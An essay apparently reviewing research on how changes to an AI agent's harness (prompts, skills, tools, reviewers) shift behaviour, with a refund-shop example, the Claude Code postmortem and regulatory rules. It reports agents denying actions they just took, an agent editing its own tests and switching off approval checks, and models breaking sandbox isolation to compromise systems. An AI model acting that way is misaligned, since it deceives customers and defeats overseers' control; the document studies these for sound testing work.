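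One of the three harnesses lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, even though differences between the set-ups account for only 0.5% of the variance. Both figures can be true because each response is either safe or unsafe, and most of the variance in such data lies between individual responses. About 74% of responses were safe, so the total variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance between the averages of the four set-ups is only about 0.0009, roughly 0.5% of the total. Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before dividing up the variation, so their 12% is not directly comparable with Gringras's 0.5%.

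The cause of the 7.3-point loss resembles the handoff failures in teams of agents. The map-reduce harness has the model split a question into parts, answer each part in a separate call and combine the results. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the calls that answered the parts almost never received the answer options. Gringras therefore attributes much of the loss to a change in the form of the question, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that the model had become less safe. The other two harnesses, which kept the question whole, changed the pooled rate by less than a point.

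### Five harnesses in a simulated bank

The agent in *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, November 2026) did work much closer to the shop's refunds than answering test questions. It served a simulated retail bank, where it could refund fees, execute transfers and cancel credit agreements. A 40-section manual set out the rules, many of which paraphrase EU law. One rule, almost the same as the shop's, allowed the agent to refund a private customer up to 50 euros in fees per conversation and required it to escalate anything above that. The bank's software never blocked a forbidden action, so compliance depended on the agent.

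Four open-weight models worked through 156 cases in each of five harnesses, which makes 3,120 episodes:

- **Pipeline:** ordinary code looked up the relevant records in advance, and the model returned a list of actions and a message to the customer.
- **Tool loop:** the model called one tool at a time, with the whole manual in its system prompt.
- **Policy by search:** the same loop without the manual in the prompt, so the model had to search for the rules.
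- **Long memory:** the tool loop plus 80 harmless entries about the customer's history.
- **Reviewer:** the tool loop, but a second session of the same model had to approve each consequential action and each message.

Code marked a case as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden. It scored the executed actions as well as the messages, because agents sometimes told customers they had not done something they had just done. Scores on an earlier version of the test were between 97.3% and 100% in every harness, so Huyut made the tasks harder before the main experiment.

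| Harness | qwen3.8-flash-next | deepseek-v4-flash | gemma-4-31b | deepseek-v4.1-flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 91.7% | 88.5% | 93.6% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Tool loop | 89.7% | 84.6% | 92.3% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Policy by search | 82.1% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 87.3% |
| Long memory | 88.5% | 85.9% | 91.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Reviewer | 93.6% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 92.1% |
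| Best minus worst, in points | 11.5 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

Pooled over the models, the harnesses' scores ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. For qwen3.8-flash-next, the gap between the best and worst harnesses was 11.5 points, and it ranked first of the four models with a reviewer but last with search. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the gap was 1.9 points, with no detectable harness effect.

Switching from the tool loop to policy by search is similar to moving rules out of the prompt and into skills. Scores fell by 1.5 points on average, but qwen3.8-flash-next lost 7.6 points and deepseek-v4-flash gained 5.1. Finding the rule mattered, as it does with skills. Agents broke a rule in 17.1% of episodes when the search returned no relevant section and in 10.3% when it returned one.

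The reviewer was the most useful addition. It reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without causing more refusals of legitimate requests, although the agent read about 1.8 times as many tokens. It did not help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a credit agreement, perhaps because it miscounted days in the same way as the agent.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that the harness matters for some models and not for others. Finding a clear effect in one model and none in another doesn't show that the two effects differ. Huyut tested that directly and got p = 0.07, which means that if the harness affected all four models equally, chance would still produce differences at least this large about 7% of the time. The evidence may be somewhat weaker than that, because the 156 cases are four variants each of 39 situations and the tests treat them as separate.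 Huyut also ran each case only once per model and harness, so the 11.5 points can't be compared with the variation between identical runs. The models were of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off, and stronger ones might behave differently.

### One model and one product

The average change across models can be close to zero when large effects on individual models cancel out. On the flattery benchmark in Gringras's study, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the pooled change was 0.4 points.

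The same thing happens with rules. Huyut's results for six of the eleven groups of rules, pooled over the four models, look like this:

| Rules about | Tool loop | Policy by search | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by third parties | 85% | 100% | 90% |
| Customers in financial difficulty | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Screening of transfers | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Fee refunds | 88% | 88% | 96% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 69% | 69% | 88% |
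| Withdrawal from credit | 67% | 71% | 67% |

Moving the manual behind a search made the agents better at protecting customers' data from third parties and worse at handling customers in financial difficulty, but the overall score fell by only 1.5 points, which could easily be dismissed as noise. In a test suite that weights eleven rules equally, a 30-point drop on one rule lowers the overall score by only 2.7 points, well within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs.

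Safety can vary in the same way. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) placed four GPT models in five harnesses built for scientific work and gave them harmful requests. Some harnesses made the model more likely to comply than it was on its own, while others made no difference or made it less likely. One harness greatly increased an older model's compliance with plainly worded requests but had no such effect on the newest model. The researchers do not know which parts of the harnesses caused these differences. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will still refuse harmful requests when it becomes part of an agent.

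The shop has one model and one product, so it can learn little about its own agent from an average over other people's models. A change with a published average effect near zero could still make its agent worse, and the shop might see none of a published 13-point gain. The shop has to compare the old and new versions on its own model and rerun the old version at least once. Suppose the rerun flips the results of 8 of 100 test conversations, four in each direction, and the new version flips 9, eight of them from pass to fail. The number of flips is almost the same, but the direction suggests a problem. The shop should also check the results for each important rule separately. Some rule will probably look worse by chance, so after a surprising drop the shop should run that rule's cases more times before blaming the change.

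### From whole harnesses to single moves

Most of these studies replace the entire harness. Switching from Claude Code to mini-SWE-agent changes the system prompt, the tools, the handling of old messages and the stopping rules together. A small total effect may mean that none of these changes matters much, or that some helped and others hurt. A single change could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than replacing the whole harness.

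Liu and Han also made narrower changes to Claude Code. Removing its file-editing tools, removing its shell and going back to a release from a year earlier each left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. This suggests that a strong coding model can work around a missing tool. It is weaker evidence about moving a rule, because an agent usually detects a missing tool but has no reason to compensate for a rule it never sees.

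Wang and colleagues built a harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. Without compaction, the conversation overflowed the context window in 67 of 72 browser episodes with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the success rate fell by 39 points. Switching off compaction made almost no difference on clinical calculations. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success on browser tasks by 18 points but did not change Qwen's. When the researchers hid the tools behind a search function, both models often found a tool and then called it directly by name, which the harness rejected. With the tools hidden, Qwen used three times as many tokens to reach the same score on the calculations.

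*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first gave the model the full conversation, while the second shortened older tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or got stuck. The first solved 43 tasks completely and the second solved 72. The second configuration also helped three other models without further adjustment. It combines two changes, so this comparison doesn't isolate a single change either, but it comes much closer than a comparison between different products.

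Both studies used unusually small contexts. Lewis allowed 20,480 tokens, and Wang and colleagues allowed 65,536 when testing single mechanisms. With the models' normal limits, compaction occurred in only 2% to 5% of the medical episodes, too rarely to explain much of the difference between harnesses. A test can show a mechanism's effect only if the mechanism runs. If the shop moves its approval rule into a skill and tests the new version with five-message conversations, compaction never starts, and the team cannot find out whether compaction removes the rule. The test set needs some conversations long enough to fill the context before the customer asks for the 260 euros.

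## Why should an architecture change be gated like a policy change?

If the shop wants to raise its approval threshold from 200 to 300 euros, a manager has to decide on the new rule and somebody works out what it will cost. If a developer moves the existing rule from the system prompt into a skill, often only another developer looks at the change, because the rule reads the same as before. The argument for putting both changes through a release gate has four steps:

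1. Customers and regulators care about what the agent does.
2. What it does depends on the model and the harness together.
3. A change to the harness can therefore alter the agent's behavioural policy while every written rule stays the same.
4. Such a change needs a test before release just as a change to the rules does.

### Where each step can fail

The first step clearly holds for the customer with the broken coffee machine, who either gets 260 euros back or doesn't, whichever file the rule is in. Regulators take a similar view, at least in banking. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its bank examiners named after the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests classifying a system's risk by the possible consequences, its authority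 and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft text.

A change can also weaken an agent's safeguards without affecting its behaviour in tests. Suppose the shop takes the 200-euro check out of the refund tool's code and relies on a sentence in the prompt, and the new version passes every test. No code now stops the agent from overpaying in a case the tests left out. Gertler and colleagues describe how such changes can add up when an agent edits its own harness. It first changes a test so that incomplete work passes, then gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval step for that tool. No single change shows the full loss of control. A gate therefore has to cover permissions and checks as well as test results,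 and compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise five changes that each lower the score by two points could all pass a five-point margin and together lower it by ten.

The second step generally holds, but not always. In the simulated bank, Huyut found that the harness made no detectable difference to one of the four models. The step can also fail when a control sits outside both the model and the harness. If the payment company refuses any refund above 200 euros without a supervisor's signature, no change to the architecture of the shop's agent can cause an unapproved refund above that limit, though it can still change what the agent promises the customer.

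The third step is only that a harness change can alter behaviour. It doesn't cover how often this happens, and the comparisons of whole harnesses suggest that many changes have little effect.

The fourth step needs two more premises. The first is that an architecture change can do as much damage as a rule change. This depends on what the agent is allowed to do, but an unapproved 260-euro refund costs the shop the same whether someone rewrote the rule or the agent never loaded it. The second is that developers can't reliably spot harmful changes by reading them, since otherwise code review would be enough.

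Architecture and policy changes need different tests, even when they are gated equally. A new refund threshold is supposed to change what the agent does, so the team has to decide whether the rule is a good one and then check that the agent follows it. Moving an existing rule within the architecture usually isn't supposed to change the agent's behavior, so the team can use the old version's behavior as the expected result.

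### Safeguards that live in the harness

A developer can correct a model's weakness by changing the harness instead of retraining the model. Suppose a model often fails to mention what blocked its work, such as a missing file, and its developer adds a system prompt instruction that makes the model report it. Another company that runs the same model in its own harness will still have the weakness unless it adds a similar instruction. Anyone who later shortens the prompt could also bring the weakness back without changing any rule about what the agent may do.

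Gertler and colleagues cite a case in which a developer measured how much a harness and system prompt changed its models' behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke through isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some outside systems. The tests ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's released products. The company then built a new evaluation, and in preliminary experiments the production harness and system prompt together reduced the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their assignment by more than a factor of 100. That figure applies only to this evaluation, and it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the harness and how much from the prompt.

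How much a safeguard in the harness matters also depends on the model. OpenAI ran an evaluation based on the same incident, without production safeguards, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This suggests that removing the safeguards would be more dangerous with Sol, but the evaluation covers only one kind of misbehaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra still drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI is broadly deploying monitoring for such behaviour. A team that removes a safeguard because it seems unnecessary with a new model should test the removal on that model and on any cheaper model that its sub-agents use.

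### Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the best-documented case of changes to a harness, the software around the model, getting past a company's checks. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had become worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, all in the harness. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called the models directly through the API.

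| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Days in use | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Older reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

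Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort gave slightly weaker results on most tasks but much shorter waits, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in an in-product message. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and the company eventually reversed the change. In this case the tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

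The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead it cleared the reasoning on every later turn of that session. The agent kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated clearing also stopped the servers from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

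This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in stale sessions, which few tests reproduce. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. When they later gave the faulty code to their automated reviewer, along with the other repositories needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

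The third change added an instruction to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the new model. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in the next release.

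The 3% figure is less well supported than the rest of the account. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it is based on, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs can differ by that much. A drop in one of several evaluations is also more likely to be due to chance than a drop in the only evaluation run. However, both models scored lower on the same evaluation, and removing one line about brevity did little harm even if the line hadn't caused the drop.

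Because the three changes reached different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

The company then adopted these controls:

- More of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, rather than the one for testing new features.
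- Every change to the system prompt goes through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers continue to test the effect of individual lines.
- New tools make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and a change meant for one model applies only to that model.
- The automated code reviewer can read additional repositories.
- Any change that might make the agent less intelligent gets a waiting period for observation, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual release.

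The last control depends on someone recognising the risk in advance. It would clearly apply to the effort setting, but it might not have applied to the clearing of old reasoning, because the developers saw that as an efficiency improvement.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* collects criticism from users, including points that the postmortem doesn't address. Some users reported that Claude Code hands tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only the detailed logs show it. One pointed out that a person notices a drop in quality during a conversation, whereas an automated pipeline may reveal it only several tasks later. Another objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files with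 234,760 tool calls, which found that the agent had shifted from reading code first towards editing first. This is a change in behavioural policy, and an outsider could measure it from traces.

### How far the lesson carries

One of the three changes altered a setting, one changed how the harness handles old context, and one added a sentence to the prompt. None of them moved a capability or rule between the prompt, a skill, a tool and a sub-agent. The change to old context comes closest to an architecture change, because it altered which parts of the agent's history the model could read. The added sentence was a new instruction about brevity, but it harmed coding.

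The checks failed for reasons that also apply to architecture changes. The context bug appeared only in a state that the tests rarely reached, just as a rule in a skill may disappear only after compaction, in a conversation longer than any test. The length limit harmed an ability that nobody associated with it, and moving a rule out of the prompt can similarly affect the rules that remain. In both cases the reviewers understood the purpose of the change but didn't foresee its effect, which supports the premise that reading a change isn't enough.

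The postmortem can't show how common such failures are, because Anthropic wrote about three changes that had gone wrong and didn't say how many others it released in the same weeks without trouble. The postmortem also doesn't show that a stricter gate would have worked. A broader set of evaluations would probably have kept the length limit from being released, but more of the same tests would not have found a bug that appeared only after an hour of idleness.

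### What official rules cover

In April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains principles that would suit agents well. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, and how often they revalidate it depends partly on the "frequency and scope of model changes". The rigour should match the model's exposure and purpose, and using a model beyond its original application calls for further analysis. But the agencies define a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so the bank's general risk management has to determine the controls for these systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that banks won't face criticism merely for departing from the guidance, and that the agencies plan to request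 information about banks' use of AI agents.

The November examiner framework covers part of this gap. A bank may reassess each use of AI before deployment and whenever a material change occurs, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The bank may consider factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, the agent's autonomy and the scope of its permissions. The framework creates no binding requirements.

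In the shop example, a reviewer using these factors would notice that replacing the refund tool with a command shell widens the agent's permissions. The reviewer could easily miss the effect of moving the approval rule into a skill, because the agent's permissions, autonomy and possible decisions stay the same on paper. Only a test would reveal that the agent now pays without asking for approval.

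The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 sets out model-risk principles for banks. Huyut notes that the statement covers AI only to the extent that banks use AI in models generally, so it has no separate rules for an agent's harness.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to supporting equal treatment of architecture and policy changes. Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition covers the whole AI system, not only the model, so moving a rule could qualify if it affected compliance. Gertler and colleagues note that the required technical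 documentation includes how the components fit together, how the provider tested them and which changes it planned in advance.

Few agents like the shop's would fall under these duties. Huyut explains that a bank's customer-service agent is not in itself a high-risk system. The Act's entry for banking covers creditworthiness assessments and credit scoring, and the obligations for those systems apply only from 2 December 2027. Gertler and colleagues also find that the EU Act and the other AI laws they reviewed have no common method for applying such duties when the harness changes independently of the model.

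US rules for medical software offer a practical model. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their application to market a device. In its guidance for AI-enabled software, the Food and Drug Administration recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods and acceptance criteria for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary procedure. The plan is in effect a release gate that a regulator approves in advance, and it gives companies an incentive to write down their tests before they know the results.

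*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) applies similar reasoning to prompts and search systems. Updates to either can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to the application's code. In regulated settings, a significant shift in behaviour may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator, so Zhou treats instability under change as a separate category of risk with its own regression tests.

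### Triggers in frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most advanced models publish frameworks that set out when they test for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Some of these frameworks cover changes around a fixed model, usually in general terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) applies to agentic systems that substantially extend the frontier of capability. It also applies to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, including major new features, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) instead required a new comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities, even if the underlying model had not grown.

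The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is voluntary, and several large developers have signed it. It explicitly lists access to additional tools as a change that can require a developer to update its safety report on a model, if that access materially changes what the model can do.

These triggers concern new and dangerous capabilities. Giving an agent a shell might activate one, because the agent can then do more. Moving the shop's approval rule into a skill would not, because the agent becomes less likely to ask first but gains no ability. A company that relied only on these frameworks would have no reason to test most of the moves developers make every week.

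### The case against gating

Each test of an agent is a whole conversation with a paid model, and the team has to run it several times because the results are noisy. Suppose the shop has 300 test conversations at 20 cents each and runs the old and new versions three times. A single change then takes 1,800 conversations and costs 360 dollars, not counting the time people spend reading traces. A team that makes ten changes a week would spend 3,600 dollars a week, mostly to confirm that the changes had no effect. Anthropic's decision to test every prompt change on every model is weak evidence that the shop should do the same, because Anthropic has far more users and runs its own models.

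Spending on tests should be proportional to the damage a change could do, as the OCC suggests for controls in general. A change to the agent's greeting may need twenty test conversations, and a change that affects payments may need the full set. Testing ten changes as a single bundle saves money, but if the score drops, any of the ten could be the cause, and Anthropic's investigation shows how hard it is to separate overlapping changes afterwards.

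Gates also cause delay, which can do harm. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because the program appeared to freeze, and a long test would have left users with that problem while it ran. If the shop discovers that its agent is paying refunds to the wrong customers, it shouldn't have to wait two days for test results before correcting the agent. The banking guidance lets a bank use a model before validation is complete when the need is urgent, provided that the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and restricts its use or monitors it more closely. The shop could release an urgent fix under the same conditions and finish the tests afterwards. Returning to a version that has already passed the tests should be even faster.

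Good data support the objection about false alarms. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one model with the same prompt and settings ten times on 150 mathematics problems. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of pairs of runs differed by three points or more. Half of those differences would look like improvements, so a gate that stops any new version scoring at least three points lower would stop about 11% of changes that have no effect. Ten such changes a week would produce roughly one false alarm a week. People who see repeated false alarms will learn to override them, and may then override a real one.

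This is a good reason not to use a crude threshold. When Arnob compared the runs problem by problem with a statistical test for paired results, the test flagged none of the pairs. But the experiment contained no real regressions, so it doesn't show how many the paired test would miss. It also used single answers to mathematics problems, and chance can affect the result at more points in an agent's long runs.

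The most serious objection is that nearly all architecture changes may be harmless, so even a good gate would mostly stop harmless ones. Suppose 5 changes in 100 do real damage, and the gate catches 80% of those while wrongly stopping 10% of the rest. It then stops 4 harmful changes and 9.5 harmless ones, so only about 30% of the changes it stops are harmful. Evidence from coding gives this objection some weight. Liu and Han found that swapping the entire harness usually flipped no more results than a rerun did, and moving one paragraph is a much smaller change.

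Whether such a gate is worthwhile depends on the cost of false alarms and of missed harmful changes. A false alarm at the shop may mean another 360 dollars of tests and a day's delay, so 9.5 of them cost about 3,400 dollars, plus the delays. The routine tests on the 86.5 changes that pass cost about 31,000 dollars more at the full price. If each harmful change would let through fifty unapproved refunds of 260 euros before anyone noticed, stopping four of them prevents 52,000 euros of unapproved payments, although some of those customers would have received approval anyway. For an agent that only recommends coffee, the same gate is probably a waste of money. Exempting changes that look harmless would save some of the testing cost, but it could let through a change like Anthropic's clearing of old reasoning, which also looked harmless.

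## What should the tests check besides the final answer?

Changes to an agent's architecture often alter the steps that lead to an answer without changing the answer itself, so the simplest test, comparing the final answer with an expected one, works poorly for them. For example, an agent could tell a customer "Your refund of 260 euros is on its way" whether a supervisor approved the payment, the model never loaded the approval rule, or the shop paid twice.

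### What a correct answer can hide

Sometimes the agent's message contradicts what it did. In the simulated bank that Huyut built, agents broke a rule in 287 of 3,120 episodes, and in 26% of those the message to the customer denied the action the agent had carried out. Typically, the agent processed a withdrawal from a credit agreement after the 14-day limit. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the period had expired and it could not process the withdrawal. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The share was highest (41%) in the pipeline harness, where the model writes its list of actions before its message. In several of those episodes, the model corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, but the withdrawal was already on the list.

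The 26% is approximate. Two language models labelled the episodes, and Huyut counted only the denials on which both agreed. Huyut also labelled 100 episodes without seeing the models' labels and mostly agreed with them. The customer's second message followed a script that assumed a refusal, which may have made a denial more likely.

Reading the bank's records would expose these cases, but an agent can also make mistakes that leave the records correct. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and insurance, and scored the outcome and the process separately. In one task, a customer reports a payment error by phone to a bank that requires written confirmation. US rules oblige the bank to tell the customer about this requirement and where to send the confirmation. An agent can file the dispute correctly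 without telling the customer either. Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right outcome, but 466 of those (80.1%) failed the process checks.

That figure depends heavily on a language model acting as judge, which alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs. The judge agreed with a human expert on 88% of 120 runs, but the team had used the same runs to refine the judge. Coded rules rejected the remaining 137 of the 466, or about 24% of the runs with the right outcome. Even that rate would be serious for a company that tests only whether the customer got the money.

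### Seven layers of a test suite

A fuller suite reads several kinds of evidence, because each kind reveals different faults.

| Layer | What the test reads | A fault it catches at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Payment and order records | Two refunds for one coffee machine |
| Forbidden and required actions | Executed calls in the trace | 260 euros paid without approval |
| Choice of tool or skill | Tool calls and loaded skills | The refund skill never loads |
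| Order of steps | Sequence of events in the trace | The agent pays first and asks the supervisor afterwards |
| Handoffs | Messages between agents | "Approval missing" becomes "approval noted" |
| Refusals of permitted requests | Records and trace, in cases where the agent should act | A 150-euro refund waits for a supervisor |
| Cost and delay | Tokens, calls and seconds | A simple question now starts three sub-agents |

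Tests of forbidden actions must check the executed calls, as Huyut's denials show. They also need to be paired with tests of permitted requests, because an agent that refuses every refund never breaks the approval rule and would pass. Huyut therefore counted violations and unnecessary refusals separately.

Tests of order matter more for some agents than for others. In three of Huyut's harnesses, agents never skipped prerequisites such as the identity check in the 144 episodes compared, although Huyut had expected them to. In CXBench, agents broke one ordering rule for insurance in 47 runs that had reached the right outcome. A team can run the order tests once on the current version of its agent to see which case applies.

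The tests should check handoffs separately because a later safeguard can hide a damaged handoff, as in the blocker experiment by Sun and colleagues. They should also measure cost, because switching harnesses often changed cost far more than it changed the success rate.

### Three tests for the refund rule

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) adapts three techniques from ordinary software testing: traces, assertions and mocks. Assertions compare the trace with the expected behaviour and stop the release if the two differ. A mock replaces the model with scripted responses, which makes that part of the run identical every time.

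The team, from BMW and Amazon Web Services, applied these to an assistant for drivers. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the assertions require the agent to look up the customer's record and then call the update tool with that number. The test doesn't check the wording of the reply, so it also works when the customer writes in German or Chinese. In another project, an agent that diagnoses cloud failures must read the system's architecture before its error logs, and the trace shows whether it did.

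For the shop's approval rule, tests at three layers might look like this:

1. A mock requests a 260-euro refund on an order without an approval. The test passes if the refund tool returns the message about approval and the payment records stay empty. A variant requests two refunds of 130 euros on the same order.
2. The real model receives "My coffee machine arrived broken, what now?" from a simulated customer who wants the money back. The test passes if no money leaves the shop by any route, a request for 260 euros reaches the supervisor, and no message says that the shop has paid. In a twin case the approval is already on record, and the agent must pay 260 euros exactly once.
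3. The real orchestrator receives a conversation in which the supervisor has not yet answered. The test stops the run at the handoff to the refund sub-agent. It passes if the handoff names the order and the amount and preserves all four fields of the blocker, above all the instruction not to pay yet.

The first test costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, but it checks only the tool's code. A mock cannot show whether the real model would have asked for approval, and most architecture changes put that choice at risk. Kohl and colleagues therefore recommend a pyramid, with many cheap tests of single parts, fewer tests of how parts interact, and a small number of complete conversations. If a lower level fails, the upper ones don't run. The team observed that failures were faster to diagnose and tests were easier to reuse, but says that measuring the benefit would take a large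 comparative study.

### Where the cases come from

In its training material for teams that use Claude Code, Anthropic recommends collecting 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, each with the outcome people accepted. These tasks form a test suite that runs on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instruction file, skills or hooks. After every production incident, the responsible team adds a test that would have caught it.

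Anthropic illustrates this with an invented example about an insurer's coding agent. The agent's instruction file says not to log the contents of requests and responses, because they can contain personal data. A developer deletes this line to shorten the file, since a skill and a hook already keep fields tagged as personal out of the logs. The edit resembles moving a rule, but in the test task the agent now logs a whole response. One free-text field in it holds a customer's name and phone number, yet the existing policy script passes because none of the fields is tagged. The failure shows up only in a separate check that searches the log for response contents, and the line is restored. A test should therefore look for the harm itself as well as for the safeguard meant to prevent it.

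Past work contains few rare cases, so a team also has to construct some. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) automates this from a written policy. It extracts up to five rules and lists every combination of them that a request could challenge, which gives at most 32. It discards contradictory combinations and searches the agent's database for records that would make each remaining combination occur. Before accepting a case, it checks that the records exist and that the agent's tools allow the correct response, which is often a refusal.

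At the shop, one such case might combine a refund above 200 euros with a request to pay it to a different card. The database matters because the same message can require different responses. "Please refund my coffee machine" should lead to a payment if the database records an approval and to a request for approval if it doesn't. Abichandani and colleagues used their cases to improve agents, and most of the small models they trained did better on tests written by people, which is only indirect evidence that the cases would find regressions.

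Teams should hide some test cases from developers, because people who adjust a prompt until every known case passes may fit the prompt to those cases. The agent must not see the checks either, so Anthropic's script deletes the test folder from the agent's working copy before each run.

### When a tool in the test disappears

If the shop merges its refund, replacement and store-credit tools into resolve_order, a test that expects a call to process_refund will fail until somebody updates it. But a test that forbids process_refund from paying more than 200 euros without approval will always pass, because no tool has that name any more. The whole suite can then pass without checking whether resolve_order follows the same approval rule.

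Behavioural tests should still work after such a refactor (a rearrangement that should not change what the agent does). The second refund test does, because it checks the payment records and the supervisor's queue, which are the same whichever tool the agent used. Structural tests refer to specific parts of the agent, so the team has to rewrite them after each refactor. The third refund test, for example, has nothing to check once the shop folds the sub-agent back into the main agent, and the assertions that Kohl and colleagues publish name particular tools. Structural tests are still worth having because they show where a fault began. A single table that translates tool names into events such as "money paid to customer" helps, because a renamed tool then needs a correction in only one place.

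If the shop moves the approval check out of the refund tool and into the prompt, the first refund test correctly fails because code no longer enforces the limit. The developer may want to delete the test as outdated. Before removing a structural test, the team should decide what now provides the protection that the test checked.

Yu and colleagues show how much a structural check can distort a comparison. In their standard set-up, the harness submits a form once the customer has confirmed it, while in an alternative the agent submits it. With GPT-5.4, the share of runs that passed on both outcome and process was 20.8% in the standard set-up and 0.8% in the alternative. Most of this gap came from checks on how the form was submitted. Without those checks, the alternative scored 18.3%, and the difference was no longer statistically clear. Whether the agent may submit forms is a legitimate question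 about permissions, but it is separate from whether customers were treated worse.

### Tests that stay with a skill

*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of what the extra layers add. It studies agents that rewrite their own skills as they gain experience, which often improves performance on the current task but worsens it on older ones. The system keeps up to 64 past runs for each skill, and a language model turns them into eight tests of three kinds. Outcome tests check the answer. Trace tests check a necessary step, such as removing duplicate documents before ranking them. Negative tests forbid patterns from earlier failures. The system adopts a new version of the skill if it passes every test, rejects it immediately if it has many critical failures, and otherwise tries to repair it up to three times.

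Across three benchmarks and four methods of rewriting skills, the tests raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5. In the standard setting they added 14% to the running time. The researchers then tried the system on 600 prepared edits, half of them harmful:

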